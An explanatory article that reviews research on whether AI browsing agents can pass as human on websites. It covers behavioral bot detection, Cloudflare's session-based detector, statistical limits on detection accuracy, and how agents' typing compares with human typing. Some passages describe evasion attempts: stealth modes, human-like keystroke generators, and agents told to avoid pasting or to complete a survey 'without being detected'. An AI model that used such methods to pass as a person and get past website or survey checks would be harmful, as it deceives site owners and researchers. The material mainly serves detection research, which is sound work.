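# Can AI Agents Imitate Human Behavior Online Well Enough to Pass as People?

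## What a website can observe about a visitor

Bot detection is the practice of telling a website's human visitors from software. Website owners use it against spam, ticket scalping, mass copying of content and logins with stolen passwords, and to count their human readers correctly. Cloudflare, whose network sits between visitors and a large share of the world's websites, puts bots at roughly 57% of web requests, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare launches Precursor to catch bots by watching entire sessions* (2026).

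Behavioral detection is one way to classify a visitor as human or automated. It relies on behavioral signatures, which are measurable patterns in how the visitor types, points, scrolls, browses or writes. AI agents have made this harder. An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions toward a goal. Browsing agents, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome and the open-source Browser Use, are AI agents that operate websites through a browser. They book flights, shop and post on forums for an operator, the person or organization that starts them.

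### One form, filled in by a person and by an agent

A script on a web page can record a visitor's mouse, key, touch and scroll events, along with their times. This record is called the event stream. For example, when a person clicks on a name field, the script can log the pointer's positions on the way there, the press and release of the mouse button, and a "focus" event when the field becomes active. Each letter typed then produces an event when the key goes down, another when the field's content changes and another when the key comes up. From these the site can compute the hold time (how long a key stays pressed) and the inter-key interval (the time between one keystroke and the next). Leaving the field triggers a "change" event. The person then moves the pointer to a "submit" button and clicks, and the browser sends the name to the server.

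*Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes a browsing agent as working in a loop. The agent observes the page, chooses an action, takes it, and uses the result to choose the next one. The observation may be a screenshot, the code that defines the page's elements, or the accessibility tree, which is a compact description of the page's buttons, links and text boxes. An agent that works from screenshots has to scroll to find a button further down the page, while one that reads the code may find it at once, even if the page hides it from people.

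For the name form, the model receives something like "text box: name; button: submit" and returns a short command to enter a given name in the text box. Software called the automation layer then turns that command into browser input. Developers usually build this layer on a general tool for controlling browsers, such as Playwright, or on the Chrome DevTools Protocol, an interface that lets other programs control Chrome. The loop then repeats, and the model receives the updated page, checks that the name is in place, and returns a command to click "submit".

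The events a page logs depend heavily on the software that carries out the agent's actions. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) had seven browsing agents and 56 students carry out tasks on a website built to record them. ChatGPT Agent and two AI browsers, OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet, pasted text into fields. Claude for Chrome by default set the field's value directly, which left a change event but no keystrokes. Browser Use, Skyvern and Manus pressed keys for at least part of the text. The students often pressed the next key before releasing the last one.

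The timing a page records can differ from the timing set in an agent's code. Browser Use's code waits 18 milliseconds between keys and holds each key for 1 millisecond, but the page recorded average waits of about 5 milliseconds and holds of about 10. Wang and colleagues think the browser queued the events and processed them in bursts. These patterns may also depend more on the version or set-up than on the product. Kang and colleagues, for example, recorded almost no key presses from Skyvern.

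Much of what looks like an agent's own behavior comes from ordinary software between the model and the page, which the model has limited control over. When Wang and colleagues told the agents to type instead of pasting, only Claude for Chrome switched from filling fields directly to sending keystrokes. The model does affect the pauses, because each call to it takes time. Kang and colleagues found that ChatGPT's agent acted in quick bursts with long waits between them. They attribute the long gaps in another agent, AutoGen, to its calling the language model before every action.

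### Five kinds of evidence

Before a page loads, the server already has network data, which describes the visitor's machine and connection rather than their behavior. The visitor's IP address usually reveals whether the connection comes from a home provider or a data center. The server also receives the headers sent with each request and the opening message of the encrypted connection, in which the browser lists the encryption methods it supports. This list varies with the software, so it often points to a particular program.

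The browser fingerprint is the set of device and software properties a browser reveals, such as screen size and fonts. It is not behavioral either, and a script collects it once the page has loaded. It can be strong evidence of an agent when the agent runs on its vendor's own computers. Wang and colleagues found that ChatGPT Agent consistently reported a screen of 1280 by 960 pixels and 13 processor cores. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) reports the same two values from a different set of test sites.

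The event stream is behavioral data, and it is the richest source for typing, pointing and scrolling. Which pages the visitor opens, in what order, and how long the visitor stays on each are also behavioral data. A server can reconstruct much of this from its request log without running any script in the browser. Behavioral data therefore overlaps somewhat with network data, because a request that carries an IP address also has an arrival time, and a series of these times reflects how quickly the visitor moves between pages.

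The last kind of evidence is written text, whose wording, length and style are behavioral. A name field provides almost no such evidence, but a forum reply may run to several paragraphs. Forum replies are also the evidence that other users of the site are most likely to have.

A website receives most of the network data with a visitor's first request, while behavioral data accumulates during the visit. When Kang and colleagues tried to identify agents as their requests came in, network features worked better at the start, and behavioral features supplemented them later. Some AI systems never produce an event stream. Fayolle and colleagues excluded general chat assistants from their experiments because these typically fetched a page with a simple request and did nothing on it that resembled a user's actions.

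### How browsing agents differ from scripted bots

A scripted bot is a program that follows fixed instructions on a website, with no language model choosing its actions. The simplest ones download a page's code without opening a browser. Others control a real browser, often through Playwright, which many agents also use. For the name form, a programmer specifies in advance which field to fill and which button to press. If the site's owner moves the button or puts a question in front of it, the script is likely to fail, whereas an agent can read the changed page and try something else. In tests by Fayolle and colleagues, browser scripts had no way to get past a CAPTCHA, while some agents solved it.

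Xu and Li (2026), in *Proof-of-Agentness*, put people, scripted bots and agents on the same shopping site with the same three tasks. Their figures for the timing of requests show how the groups differ:

| Median per visit | People | Scripted bots | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from first to last request | 39.4 s | 4.4 s | 43.6 s |
| Gap between requests | 0.6 s | 0.4 s | 3.2 s |

Agents' visits last about as long as people's, but the gaps between their requests differ from those of both people and bots. Xu and Li give these numbers little weight because anyone running a bot or an agent can easily change its timing, and the human data come from twelve participants. Their network data separated the groups even less well. Bots and agents that used the same tool had identical network fingerprints, and ordinary Chrome's fingerprint matched those of several automated set-ups.

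Older bot detection often relied on clues about the machine: a data center's IP address, a browser unable to run a page's scripts, a header identifying the browser as "headless" (running without a visible window), or the flag a browser sets when a program controls it. Some of these clues still work against some agents. Kang and colleagues found the headless marker in every request from the Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents they ran.

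An agent that runs as an extension in its user's browser, on a home computer, can avoid most of these signs. The browser is real, the IP address belongs to a household, and the cookies and logins belong to a person. Fayolle and colleagues found that agents on local machines took on the good reputation of the local IP address and often had the same encryption fingerprint as browsers under human control. Some cloud agents also reached the test sites from residential addresses, so a residential address does not prove that the software is running in a home.

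It is less clear how much the browser fingerprint can still help in this situation. Wang and colleagues found it a weak guide, since Atlas, Browser Use and Claude for Chrome all produced the same fingerprint on the same Mac. No student in the study shared a fingerprint with an agent, but the students used their own computers, and the researchers warn against drawing conclusions from the lack of overlap. Fayolle and colleagues made a closer comparison by browsing by hand on the same two Linux machines that ran their local agents. A classifier using browser data alone still told almost all the tools and the humans apart. With only two machines, though, it may have picked up incidental differences between set-ups. Behavioral evidence has the advantage of not depending on the agent having an unusual computer.

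### From puzzles to scoring in the background

The CAPTCHA, a task meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, decided at a single checkpoint whether a visitor was human. Over two decades, as Fayolle and colleagues recount, designers went from distorted text to images, audio, puzzles and small games, while machine learning got better at solving them and attackers paid workers to solve the rest. Newer versions ask for a single click on a checkbox, or for nothing, and base the decision on cursor movements, cookies and the history of the device. Browser fingerprinting and risk scores developed alongside the puzzles. Websites now use more of a visit as evidence, but the July 2026 essay *Cloudflare Precursor* points out that the newer methods were added to the older ones rather than replacing them, and that researchers were already grouping web logs by session around 2010.

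Precursor, which Cloudflare began rolling out to all customers on July 13, 2026, extends that stretch to the entire session. Cloudflare's *Precursor introduces session-based bot detection* (2026) describes it as a script in the visitor's browser that supports continuous evaluation of behavior. In the company's launch post, *Introducing Precursor*, Elmore and Wolters explain that Cloudflare inserts the script into a site's pages as they pass through its network. The script logs pointer movement, keyboard activity, changes of focus and whether the page is visible, and sends the data back at intervals. Cloudflare's servers then check these streams against each other, for example to see whether keyboard events occur only while a text field is active. The script records the rhythm of typing but not which keys were pressed, so on the name form it would capture how someone typed but not the name.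 The record is kept even if the visitor reloads the page.

A site's owner can run Precursor in two modes, according to Cloudflare's documentation, *Precursor*. "Monitor" mode only collects signals. In "Armed" mode, the signals can change the visitor's bot score, Cloudflare's estimate of how likely a request is to be automated, and can cancel the clearance of a visitor who has already passed a challenge.

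Elmore and Wolters justify all this by arguing that modern automation can look legitimate "in short bursts" but struggles to behave consistently like a person over time. That is plausible, but their post offers little evidence for it. Its worked example is a mouse-automation library, not a language-model agent, and the library moves the pointer in perfectly straight lines, which are easy to detect. *Cloudflare Precursor* notes that no independent tests of accuracy were available at launch, and that Cloudflare had not published how often the system misjudges different groups of users. People who rely on a keyboard alone, a screen reader or voice control may produce event streams quite unlike other people's.

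A single session can also be partly human and partly automated, so neither label is correct for the whole session. In *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*, Cloudflare's August 2026 follow-up post on Precursor's early use, Lee and Elmore report 206 million evaluations in 24 hours across 73,438 "zones" (roughly, domains). They say that behavior often shifts from human to agent and back within a session, as when a shopper browses by hand and leaves the checkout to an assistant, but they give no figure for how often this happens.

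### What "well enough to pass" depends on

What can be observed about a visitor depends partly on who or what is judging. A forum member reads a reply and may notice when it was posted. Precursor receives the typing rhythm but not the words. A server that runs no scripts has little more than its request log. An agent could easily convince one of these judges and fail to convince another.

How much of a visitor's activity a website observes also matters. A single name that appears in a field without keystrokes is weak evidence of an agent, because people paste text and browsers autofill forms. If text kept appearing this way throughout a long session, with no pointer movement between fields, that would be much stronger evidence.

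It also matters whether an agent's makers wanted it to pass as a person. ChatGPT Agent signs its requests in a way that identifies it, so it does not appear designed to pass. Some other agents offer "stealth" modes, but the modes that Fayolle and colleagues tested mainly altered the browser or its connection, and often made the agent easier to detect. We can learn little from either case about an agent built to type and point like a person. An agent with default settings that pastes a name instantly most likely does so because pasting is the simplest way to fill in the field.

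## How to measure whether an imitation is convincing

Suppose a website records one number for each visit, such as the average hold time. If agents produce every value as often as people do, no detector that has only this number can tell the two apart. If the agents' values never overlap with people's, a perfect detector is possible. Most real cases fall in between.

### The best accuracy a detector can reach

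Total variation distance (TV) measures how much agents' behavior differs from people's. It is the largest gap, over all events that a record can show, between how often an event happens in agents' visits and how often it happens in people's. For example, if text appeared without keystrokes in 70% of agents' visits and 20% of people's, TV would be at least 0.5, and higher if some other event had a larger gap. TV is 0 when the two groups behave identically and 1 when their records never overlap.

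A limit on accuracy follows almost directly. A detector that answers yes or no amounts to a list of the records it flags. Its recall is the share of agents it catches, and its false positive rate is the share of humans it wrongly flags. "This record is on the list" is itself an event, so recall minus the false positive rate can't exceed TV. With equal numbers of humans and agents:

accuracy = ½ × recall + ½ × (1 − false positive rate)
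= ½ × (1 + recall − false positive rate)
≤ ½ × (1 + TV)

A detector reaches this limit by flagging every record that agents produce more often than people do. If TV is 0.5, the best possible accuracy is 75%. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) gives the same limit in terms of errors. The false positive rate and the share of missed agents add up to at least 1 − TV. The paper applies this limit to text, but it holds for any kind of record.

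Many detectors produce a score, and the website chooses the threshold above which to flag a visitor. A common measure of such a detector is its AUC, the chance that it scores a random agent as more agent-like than a random human. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. TV also limits the AUC, because the AUC is the average recall over all false positive rates, and recall at any given rate can be at most that rate plus TV. Averaging this limit, with recall capped at 1, gives the bound in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023): AUC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2. For a TV of 0.1, the AUC can't be higher than about 0.6.

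Researchers can't calculate total variation distance (TV) exactly for anything as complicated as an event stream, but they can estimate a minimum by training a classifier to tell humans from agents and testing it on new sessions. An accuracy of 90% on equal numbers of humans and agents means that TV is at least 0.8, give or take sampling error. A classifier that does no better than guessing is much weaker evidence that TV is low, because a better classifier may exist. TV also depends on what the website records. For example, an agent's forum reply could be worded much like a person's even if the keystrokes that produced it were nothing like a person's.

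### How small differences add up

Suppose a detector gives each action a score. People's scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and agents' scores follow the same distribution shifted up by half a standard deviation. The most accurate rule is to flag any score above 0.25, halfway between the means. This rule is correct with probability Φ(0.25), or about 60%, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

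If the detector averages the scores of n independent actions, the gap between the means is still 0.5, but the standard deviation of the average shrinks to 1/√n. The best accuracy becomes Φ(0.25√n):

| Independent actions | TV | Best accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 60% | 0.64 |
| 25 | 0.79 | 89% | 0.96 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 99% | over 0.99 |

An agent whose every click looks passable can still be easy to detect over a session. Making the agent more human-like delays detection. If the gap per action were half as large, the detector would need four times as many actions to reach the same accuracy. Chakraborty and colleagues prove more generally that, with independent samples, total variation distance (TV) approaches 1 exponentially fast as the samples accumulate, unless the two distributions are identical. Their motivating example is a social media account with many posts. *Towards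 Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, calls the detection limit for a single text pessimistic for the same reason.

In one experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues gave a simple classifier two texts from the same source instead of one, and its AUC rose from 0.73 to 0.97. The normal model predicts a rise to only about 0.81, so I don't expect such a large jump to be typical.

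All of this assumes that actions are independent, but actions within a session usually aren't. A person has the same hand, mouse and mood throughout, so someone who makes one unusually slow click will probably make more. Suppose that the scores of any two actions in a session have a correlation of 0.1, for people and agents alike. Then n actions provide only as much evidence as n/(1 + 0.1(n − 1)) independent ones. For 25 actions, that is about 7, and the best accuracy falls from 89% to 75%. For 100 actions, it is about 9, and the best accuracy is 78%. Accuracy never exceeds 79%, however long the session lasts. Near that limit, a second kind of evidence, such as typing, would help more than further clicks.

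Correlations between actions can also reveal an agent. If every pause in a session is a plausible length but all are nearly the same length, a detector has to compare the pauses with each other to find the pattern.

Data on phone swipes suggest that correlation has a large effect. *FETA* (Georgiev, Eberz and colleagues, 2022) studied systems that recognize a phone's owner by touch. The equal error rate, measured at the threshold where the system rejects the owner as often as it accepts someone else, was 8.2% with one swipe, 5.9% with two and under 3% with twelve. Under the normal model, two independent swipes would have lowered it to about 2.5%, and twelve to less than one in a million. This comparison is rough because the published figures are averages over many users, but the gap is very wide.

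For agents, Wang and colleagues found that their classifier improved as it received more of each session. When it used behavior alone, it leveled off after about three minutes. Most of their agents had finished the task by then, so it may have leveled off only because there was nothing left to observe.

### Fixed detectors, retrained classifiers and human judges

An agent can be tested against a fixed detector, which has not been retrained on that agent, or against a classifier retrained on examples of its behavior. The first test is roughly what a new agent faces on an ordinary website. The second is much harder to pass, because any consistent difference from people can reveal the agent, including differences nobody had thought to look for.

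In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on the same agent behavior with and without agent sessions in the training data. They first trained four detectors to tell people from simulated scripted bots, then tested them on 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated Chrome through Playwright. A simple neural network misclassified 39.1% of the agent sessions as human, a transformer 34.5%, a random forest 30.0% and XGBoost none. When the researchers added agent sessions to the training data as a third category, the classifiers made no errors on agents in any of 30 runs.

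Choudhary and colleagues attribute the first result to the labels, arguing that a detector with only the labels "human" and "bot" has no category for an agent. I don't find this convincing, since XGBoost had the same two labels and caught every agent. They also concede that a two-label detector would catch agents if its training data included agents labeled as bots. Detection seems to depend on whether the detector was trained on examples of agents.

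A website can retrain its classifier on an agent only if it has recordings it knows came from that agent. Wang and colleagues built their classifier to recognize seven known agents, and suggest only that some of the differences might carry over to others. So an agent that a retrained classifier always catches may still get past most websites.

A detector can also catch an agent whose behavior is indistinguishable from people's. If the agent's event stream had exactly the same distribution as people's, a fixed detector that used only the event stream would flag agents and people equally often. But a detector that also used the IP address might block the agent for connecting from a data center. *Turing Test on Screen* (Zhu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that agents on phones could reduce the accuracy of some single-measure detection rules to near chance, while trained classifiers mostly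 stayed above 90% accuracy.

Fooling a human judge is a separate test from passing a check on typing, because a forum member sees the words but not the keystrokes. An agent that pastes its replies might convince every reader but fail the simplest typing check. Readers might also recognize an agent from its first sentence, even if its typing rhythm is flawless.

Human judges can also do worse than guessing, as happens in a Turing test when they pick the machine as the human more often than they pick the person. Suppose a judge reads equal numbers of posts by people and agents, one at a time, and labels only 30% of them correctly. The agents have fooled this judge, but reversing the judge's answers would make 70% of them correct, so TV must be at least 0.4. This means the agents are noticeably different from people, even though the judge misread the difference.

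### Why the share of agents matters

Recall and the false positive rate don't tell a website how far to trust a flag. That also depends on the base rate, the share of visitors who are agents. Take 10,000 sessions and a detector with a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 2%. If 5% of the sessions are agents, the detector flags 475 of the 500 agents and 190 of the 9,500 humans, so 71% of its flags are right. This last figure is the detector's precision. The same detector gives very different results at other base rates:

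| Share of agents | Agents flagged | Humans flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| 5% | 475 | 190 | 71% |
| 50% | 4,750 | 100 | 98% |

Cloudflare's estimate that bots make 57% of web requests is not enough to determine which row applies, because it covers requests rather than sessions and includes every kind of bot. The share of bot traffic probably also varies within a site, for example between a login page and a help page.

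A high AUC can hide this problem, because the AUC doesn't depend on the base rate. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) describes a detector with 99% recall and a 1% false positive rate. If there is one attack for every 100 harmless cases, the detector raises 100 false alarms for every 99 correct ones. The paper recommends reporting precision alongside recall, and calculating the AUC only over false positive rates low enough to be practical.

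Accuracy can mislead as well. When 5% of sessions are agents, a detector that flags nobody is 95% accurate. Recall alone can also mislead. When Choudhary and colleagues searched for the fewest features that would suffice, a classifier using a single feature caught every agent, but only because it labeled every session "agent". Its precision was 0.33 and its AUC was 0.50.

Several studies instead report F1, which combines precision and recall into one number with a maximum of 1. Because it includes precision, F1 also depends on the mix of humans and agents in the test data, which rarely matches the mix on a real website.

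### How a study can mislead

A classifier will use any difference between its two sets of data, even one unrelated to being human. Arp and colleagues showed this with Android malware. They trained two detectors on harmless apps from Google Play and malicious apps from Chinese app stores. When they took both kinds from Google Play instead, recall fell from 96% to 85% for one detector and from 88% to 73% for the other. One of the strongest signs of a harmless app had been the address play.google.com. They also reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found at least three common flaws in each.

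Behavioral studies have the same problem when humans and agents do different tasks. In Choudhary and colleagues' data, the people solved CAPTCHAs with a mouse, while the agents filled in forms, logged in, scrolled and read articles. A classifier could do very well by learning that anyone who types is an agent. To address this, the researchers removed the features most closely tied to the task, such as typing speed, and the classifiers still caught every agent. But they kept the rate of mouse-movement events, one of only two features that a later version of their classifier needed. That rate probably also depends on the task, since solving a visual CAPTCHA takes more mouse movement than reading an article. Their check therefore only partly answers the objection, and they call for human data from matching tasks.

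Wang and colleagues avoided this by giving the students and the agents the same three tasks. Even so, their results depended on whether the classifier had been trained on the task. Using behavior alone, it reached an F1 of 0.999 when all three tasks appeared in both the training and test data. When they trained it on two tasks and tested it on the third, F1 fell to 0.80 for the forum, 0.74 for shopping and 0.63 for booking a flight. These scores also drop when the classifier mistakes one agent for another, so they don't show how many agents would have passed as people.

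Adding browser fingerprints brought F1 on the unfamiliar task back up to between 0.93 and 0.97. However, the same computers appeared in training and test data, so a classifier could score well by recognizing them. Each student did every task three times on their own machine, and the locally run agents shared a few machines belonging to the researchers.

Removing the fingerprint doesn't fully solve this, because behavior also carries traces of the device. Georgiev and colleagues trained a classifier to predict which of nine iPhone models a swipe came from. When tested on people whose swipes were not in the training data, it was right 44% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing.

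They also measured how much such flaws improve a system's apparent performance. When they split each user's swipes at random between training and test data, the error rate was 6.4%, but when they kept whole sessions apart, it was about 10%. Mixing phone models lowered the error by another 2.5 to 4.5 percentage points, since the system could partly tell people apart by their phones. With all the flaws together, the error was 4.9%, compared with 13.8% in a realistic test. Their task was to tell one person from another, so the numbers may not apply to agents, but a random split of sessions could inflate results in the same way.

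The remedy is to keep the people, devices and tasks in the test data separate from those in the training data. Researchers have known this for years, but the review *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) still advises reading Arp and colleagues' list of flaws before designing an experiment.

Separation doesn't make up for testing on too few people, though. If a detector wrongly flags none of 56 people, the true share of people it would flag could still be about 5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Recording each person nine times doesn't help much, because one person's sessions resemble each other. In the example with 10,000 sessions and 500 agents, a 5% false positive rate would mean flagging 475 humans, the same as the number of agents caught.

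## Typing rhythm and corrections

To judge whether software types like a person, several researchers have used the same record of human typing, from *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes* (Dhakal, Feit and colleagues, 2018). It comes from an online test in which volunteers memorized an English sentence, then typed it as quickly and accurately as they could. The final data cover 168,960 people, who typed 15 sentences each.

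### What human typing looks like

| Average in the Aalto data | Everyone | Fastest 10% | Slowest 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per minute | 52 | 90 | 21 |
| Hold time | 116 ms | 104 ms | 129 ms |
| Time from one key press to the next | 239 ms | 122 ms | 481 ms |
| Presses that overlap the previous one | 25% | 50% | 8% |
| Presses of Backspace or Delete | 6.3% | 3.4% | 9.1% |

The slowest typists hold each key only about 25 milliseconds longer than the fastest, but take four times as long to get from one key to the next. Hardly anyone averaged less than about 60 milliseconds between presses.

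Fast typists save time partly by pressing a key before they have released the last one. Dhakal and colleagues call this rollover, and the two presses typically overlap by about 30 milliseconds. Speed also depends on which letters are next to each other. Fast typists take longer to repeat a letter (145 milliseconds) than to type two letters with different hands (109 milliseconds), while slow typists take less time to repeat a letter (231 milliseconds) than to use different hands (409 milliseconds). A program that adds the same random delay after every key would therefore miss much of this pattern, even if its average speed were right.

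The volunteers pressed Backspace or Delete a little over twice per sentence and still left errors in about 1.2% of the text.

These norms describe a particular group doing a particular task. The volunteers came from a website that offers typing tests and courses, 72% of them had taken a typing course, and more than half of those who started the test never finished it. They used full-sized or laptop keyboards. For phones, *How do People Type on Mobile Devices?* (Palin, Feit and colleagues) measured an average of 36 words per minute among 37,370 volunteers, with about twice the rate of uncorrected errors found in the keyboard study. Participants in both studies copied a given text, so the data contain few of the pauses people make while deciding what to write.

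### How FP-Agent compared agents with people

Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria's *FP-Agent* is the most detailed comparison of agents' typing with people's. The researchers ran each of seven browsing agents about 1,000 times, divided equally among three tasks: booking a flight, shopping for keyboards, and posting a summary of a forum thread as a reply. They ran the local agents on a MacBook, a Windows laptop and a Linux desktop, where supported. Fifty-six students did the same tasks and produced 546 records, slightly more than three per task each, presumably because some did extra runs. Each agent and student used a separate copy of the website at a secret address, so the researchers knew who had produced each record.

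Wang and colleagues computed 50 behavioral features from each record. They list 24 for the mouse, 16 for typing and 10 for scrolling. The typing features include the average, median and spread of hold times and inter-key intervals, the number of corrections, and whether the page logged a paste. Another 418 features describe the browser fingerprint. They then trained XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, to sort records into eight classes, one for each of the seven agents and one for humans. They used a random 80% of the records for training and the rest for testing.

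They report the results as F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. The detector in the earlier example, with a recall of 95% and a precision of 71%, has an F1 of about 0.8. If 5% of visitors are agents, a detector that flags everyone has perfect recall but an F1 below 0.1. With eight classes, each class has its own F1, and the overall figure is an average.

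| Features used | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser fingerprint | 0.884 | 0.841 | 0.822 |
| Behavior | 0.9994 | 0.9994 | 0.9994 |
| Both | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The test set had about 1,500 records, so an F1 of 0.9994 means roughly one mistake. The fingerprint classifier did worse mainly because it confused Atlas, Browser Use and Claude for Chrome with one another, so its score of 0.82 doesn't mean it misclassified many agents as people.

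Typing contributed a lot to the behavioral result. When the classifier had all the features, whether the page logged a paste ranked first in importance, median hold time third, and median inter-key interval fourth. Mouse movement and scrolling also separated the groups.

### How each agent enters text

Three of the agents paste text, but in different ways. ChatGPT Agent presses Ctrl+V, even when its browser reports that it is running on a Mac, where the shortcut is Cmd+V. On the Mac, Atlas and Comet trigger a paste event without pressing any keys. On Windows, Comet first selects everything in the field with Ctrl+A, holding the keys for about 3 milliseconds.

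The other four agents can produce keystrokes. Wang and colleagues measured the inter-key interval from the release of one key to the press of the next, while the Aalto team measured from press to press. Adding the hold time to Wang and colleagues' figure makes the two roughly comparable:

| Mean (standard deviation) | Hold time | Release to next press | Press to press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 97 ms (27) | 120 ms (79) | about 218 ms |
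| Manus | 53 ms (0.5) | 1.4 ms (0.2) | about 54 ms |
| Skyvern | 11 ms (0.6) | 9.5 ms (0.8) | about 21 ms |
| Browser Use | 10 ms (0.9) | 5.3 ms (0.2) | about 16 ms |
| Claude for Chrome, told to type | 0.9 ms (0.2) | 0.6 ms (0.2) | about 1.5 ms |

The students' average typing speed is close to the Aalto average. Manus, the slowest of the agents, types at about 220 words per minute, and Claude for Chrome at about 8,000. Claude normally fills fields by program and used keystrokes only in the forum task, where the prompt told every agent to type. Its typing there looks even less human than Manus's.

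The agents' typing is also far too regular. Manus's key hold times have a standard deviation of half a millisecond, compared with 27 milliseconds for the students. Slowing Manus down to human speed would not remove that difference.

If a text is longer than 20 characters, Skyvern inserts all but the last 20 programmatically, then types those 20 about 10 milliseconds apart. A long forum reply therefore appears almost complete before the first key press.

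Delete made up 7% of Manus's keystrokes and 2% of Skyvern's, and the students' rate was similar. But the agents weren't fixing typing mistakes. Manus pressed Delete before it started on a field, probably to clear it. Skyvern typed a text, deleted all of it and typed another version with the same meaning, perhaps because the language model had produced several. A detector could easily pick up this difference by looking at where the corrections occur, but not by only counting them.

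### How far these results carry

The F1 of 0.9994 reflects how easy the test was as much as how good the classifier was. All seven agents ran with their ordinary settings, and none appeared to be trying to pass as a person. The random split also put records from the same students and computers in both the training and test data, and the score fell sharply on unfamiliar tasks, as described earlier.

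These weaknesses matter less for the gap in typing speed than for the overall score, because no choice of training data can explain why one group averages 218 milliseconds between key presses and another averages 16. The weaknesses matter more for telling agents apart. Browser Use and Skyvern differ by only a few milliseconds, and a slower computer might blur that difference because the browser's own processing affects the times.

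The sample is probably a bigger problem, because undergraduates on their own computers are unlikely to include many people who type with one finger, dictate, or use a switch or an eye tracker. Someone who dictates a reply may produce no keystrokes, like Claude for Chrome with its default settings. The study doesn't show how often a website would mistake such people for agents.

Wang and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as developers make agents more human-like. That seems right at least for typing speed, because the delays in the table come mostly from the automation layer, which developers have had little reason to slow down so far.

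### Asking an agent to type like a person

Survey researchers have a practical interest in typing behaviour because agents can now fill in paid questionnaires. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) advised them to log how long each key is held, the time between keystrokes and the use of Backspace, arguing that these were hard for agents to imitate consistently.

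An operator's simplest option is to ask the agent to behave like a person. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) did this in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, running each of nine combinations of language model and software 40 times on a survey about attitudes to AI. The prompt told the agents to vary their pace, include some thinking pauses, and never paste. Comet and ChatGPT Agent still tried to paste in every run.

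The survey recorded how long each agent spent in five text boxes, each asking for a word or short phrase. Manus's median was 0.08 to 0.10 seconds in the first four, less time than the average person in the Aalto data holds down a single key. Five of the other combinations used different language models with the same browser extension, Nanobrowser, and their medians were between 3.0 and 3.6 seconds in every box. The extension seems to have set this pace, since the times would probably have differed more if the models had set it. The instruction to vary the pace seems to have had little effect.

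Three seconds is a plausible time for typing a short phrase. The open models run in Nanobrowser also behaved more like people, in timing and other ways, than the commercial agents did. But Rilla and colleagues measured the time spent on each text box, not each keystroke, so an agent could have waited three seconds and then entered everything at once. Their results show that timing alone can fail to distinguish an agent from a person, but not whether keystroke data would have revealed the difference.

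Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, logged keystrokes when they gave their own survey to agents from Anthropic, Google and Perplexity. Google's agent refused to take part. Perplexity's agent pasted its answers and got stuck when the researchers disabled pasting. Anthropic's agent, Claude, still completed 18 of 30 runs with pasting disabled, but the log contained no keyboard events from it. The page did record its other activity, such as mouse movements, so the missing keystrokes were a sign of an agent. Asking the agents to finish the survey "naturally without being detected" mostly backfired. On the basic survey, Claude's completions fell from five in ten to three, and Perplexity's fell from ten to two.

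Paste events are weaker evidence of an agent on a site where people paste too. Xu and Malkin surveyed 250 people before browsing agents were widely available. Where the researchers allowed copying and pasting, 31% of responses included at least one copy or paste. Many of these people were apparently pasting text from a chatbot. In such cases, it may be correct to infer from the log that a language model wrote the answer, but a person was still operating the browser.

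### Earlier programs that generate keystrokes

Software that imitates typing is older than browsing agents, and people working on detection wrote much of it. They needed labeled examples of bots to train detectors, and these were scarce. Most bots also didn't try to type realistically, so recordings of them would have prepared a detector poorly for one that did.

In *BeCAPTCHA-Type*, DeAlcala, Morales and colleagues (2022) used the Aalto data to build three keystroke generators. The first drew hold times and inter-key intervals from the distribution for all typists, and the second drew them from the distribution for a single typist. The third was a neural network that learned separate timings for each key. They then tested detectors on sequences of 30 keystrokes.

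A detector trained only on human typing was about 50% accurate, no better than guessing. Detectors also trained on examples from the generator did much better. With training data from 500 people and 500 synthetic typists, the best one was at least 99% accurate, whichever generator had produced the fakes. Choudhary and colleagues found a similar but smaller contrast between fixed detectors and retrained classifiers for agents.

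Some detectors recognized fakes only from the generator they had trained on. One, a random forest, had a perfect score on fakes drawn from the all-typist distribution, but its accuracy fell to 51% on fakes from the neural network. A detector that processed the keystrokes in order was still 99% accurate. So a website might not need examples of every generator, but these were only two, and both came from the same laboratory and the same human data.

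The single-typist generator was the hardest to detect, even though its timings did not depend on which key was pressed. DeAlcala and colleagues conclude that it matters more for the timings to fit together than for each to fit its key. None of the three generators modeled both one person's habits and the differences between keys. They also took their text from real participants, so they did not choose what to write or when to change it.

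Acien and colleagues (2025) designed KeyGAN to produce typing data for research on Parkinson's disease, which affects fine motor control. They tested it on a system that recognizes people by their typing and on another that looks for signs of the disease. KeyGAN fooled the recognition system more often than a simple random generator did, and its output could replace almost 20% of the real patients' samples in training without making the disease classifier worse. Neither system was built to detect bots, so these results provide little evidence about whether KeyGAN's typing would pass as human on a website.

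### Composing and copying

When people write something of their own, they stop to think, type a burst of words, and go back to revise. *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification* (Condrey, 2026) describes planning pauses of one to five seconds, separated by bursts that often match a clause. A person copying a finished text has less reason to stop before a difficult phrase, because someone has already worked out the wording.

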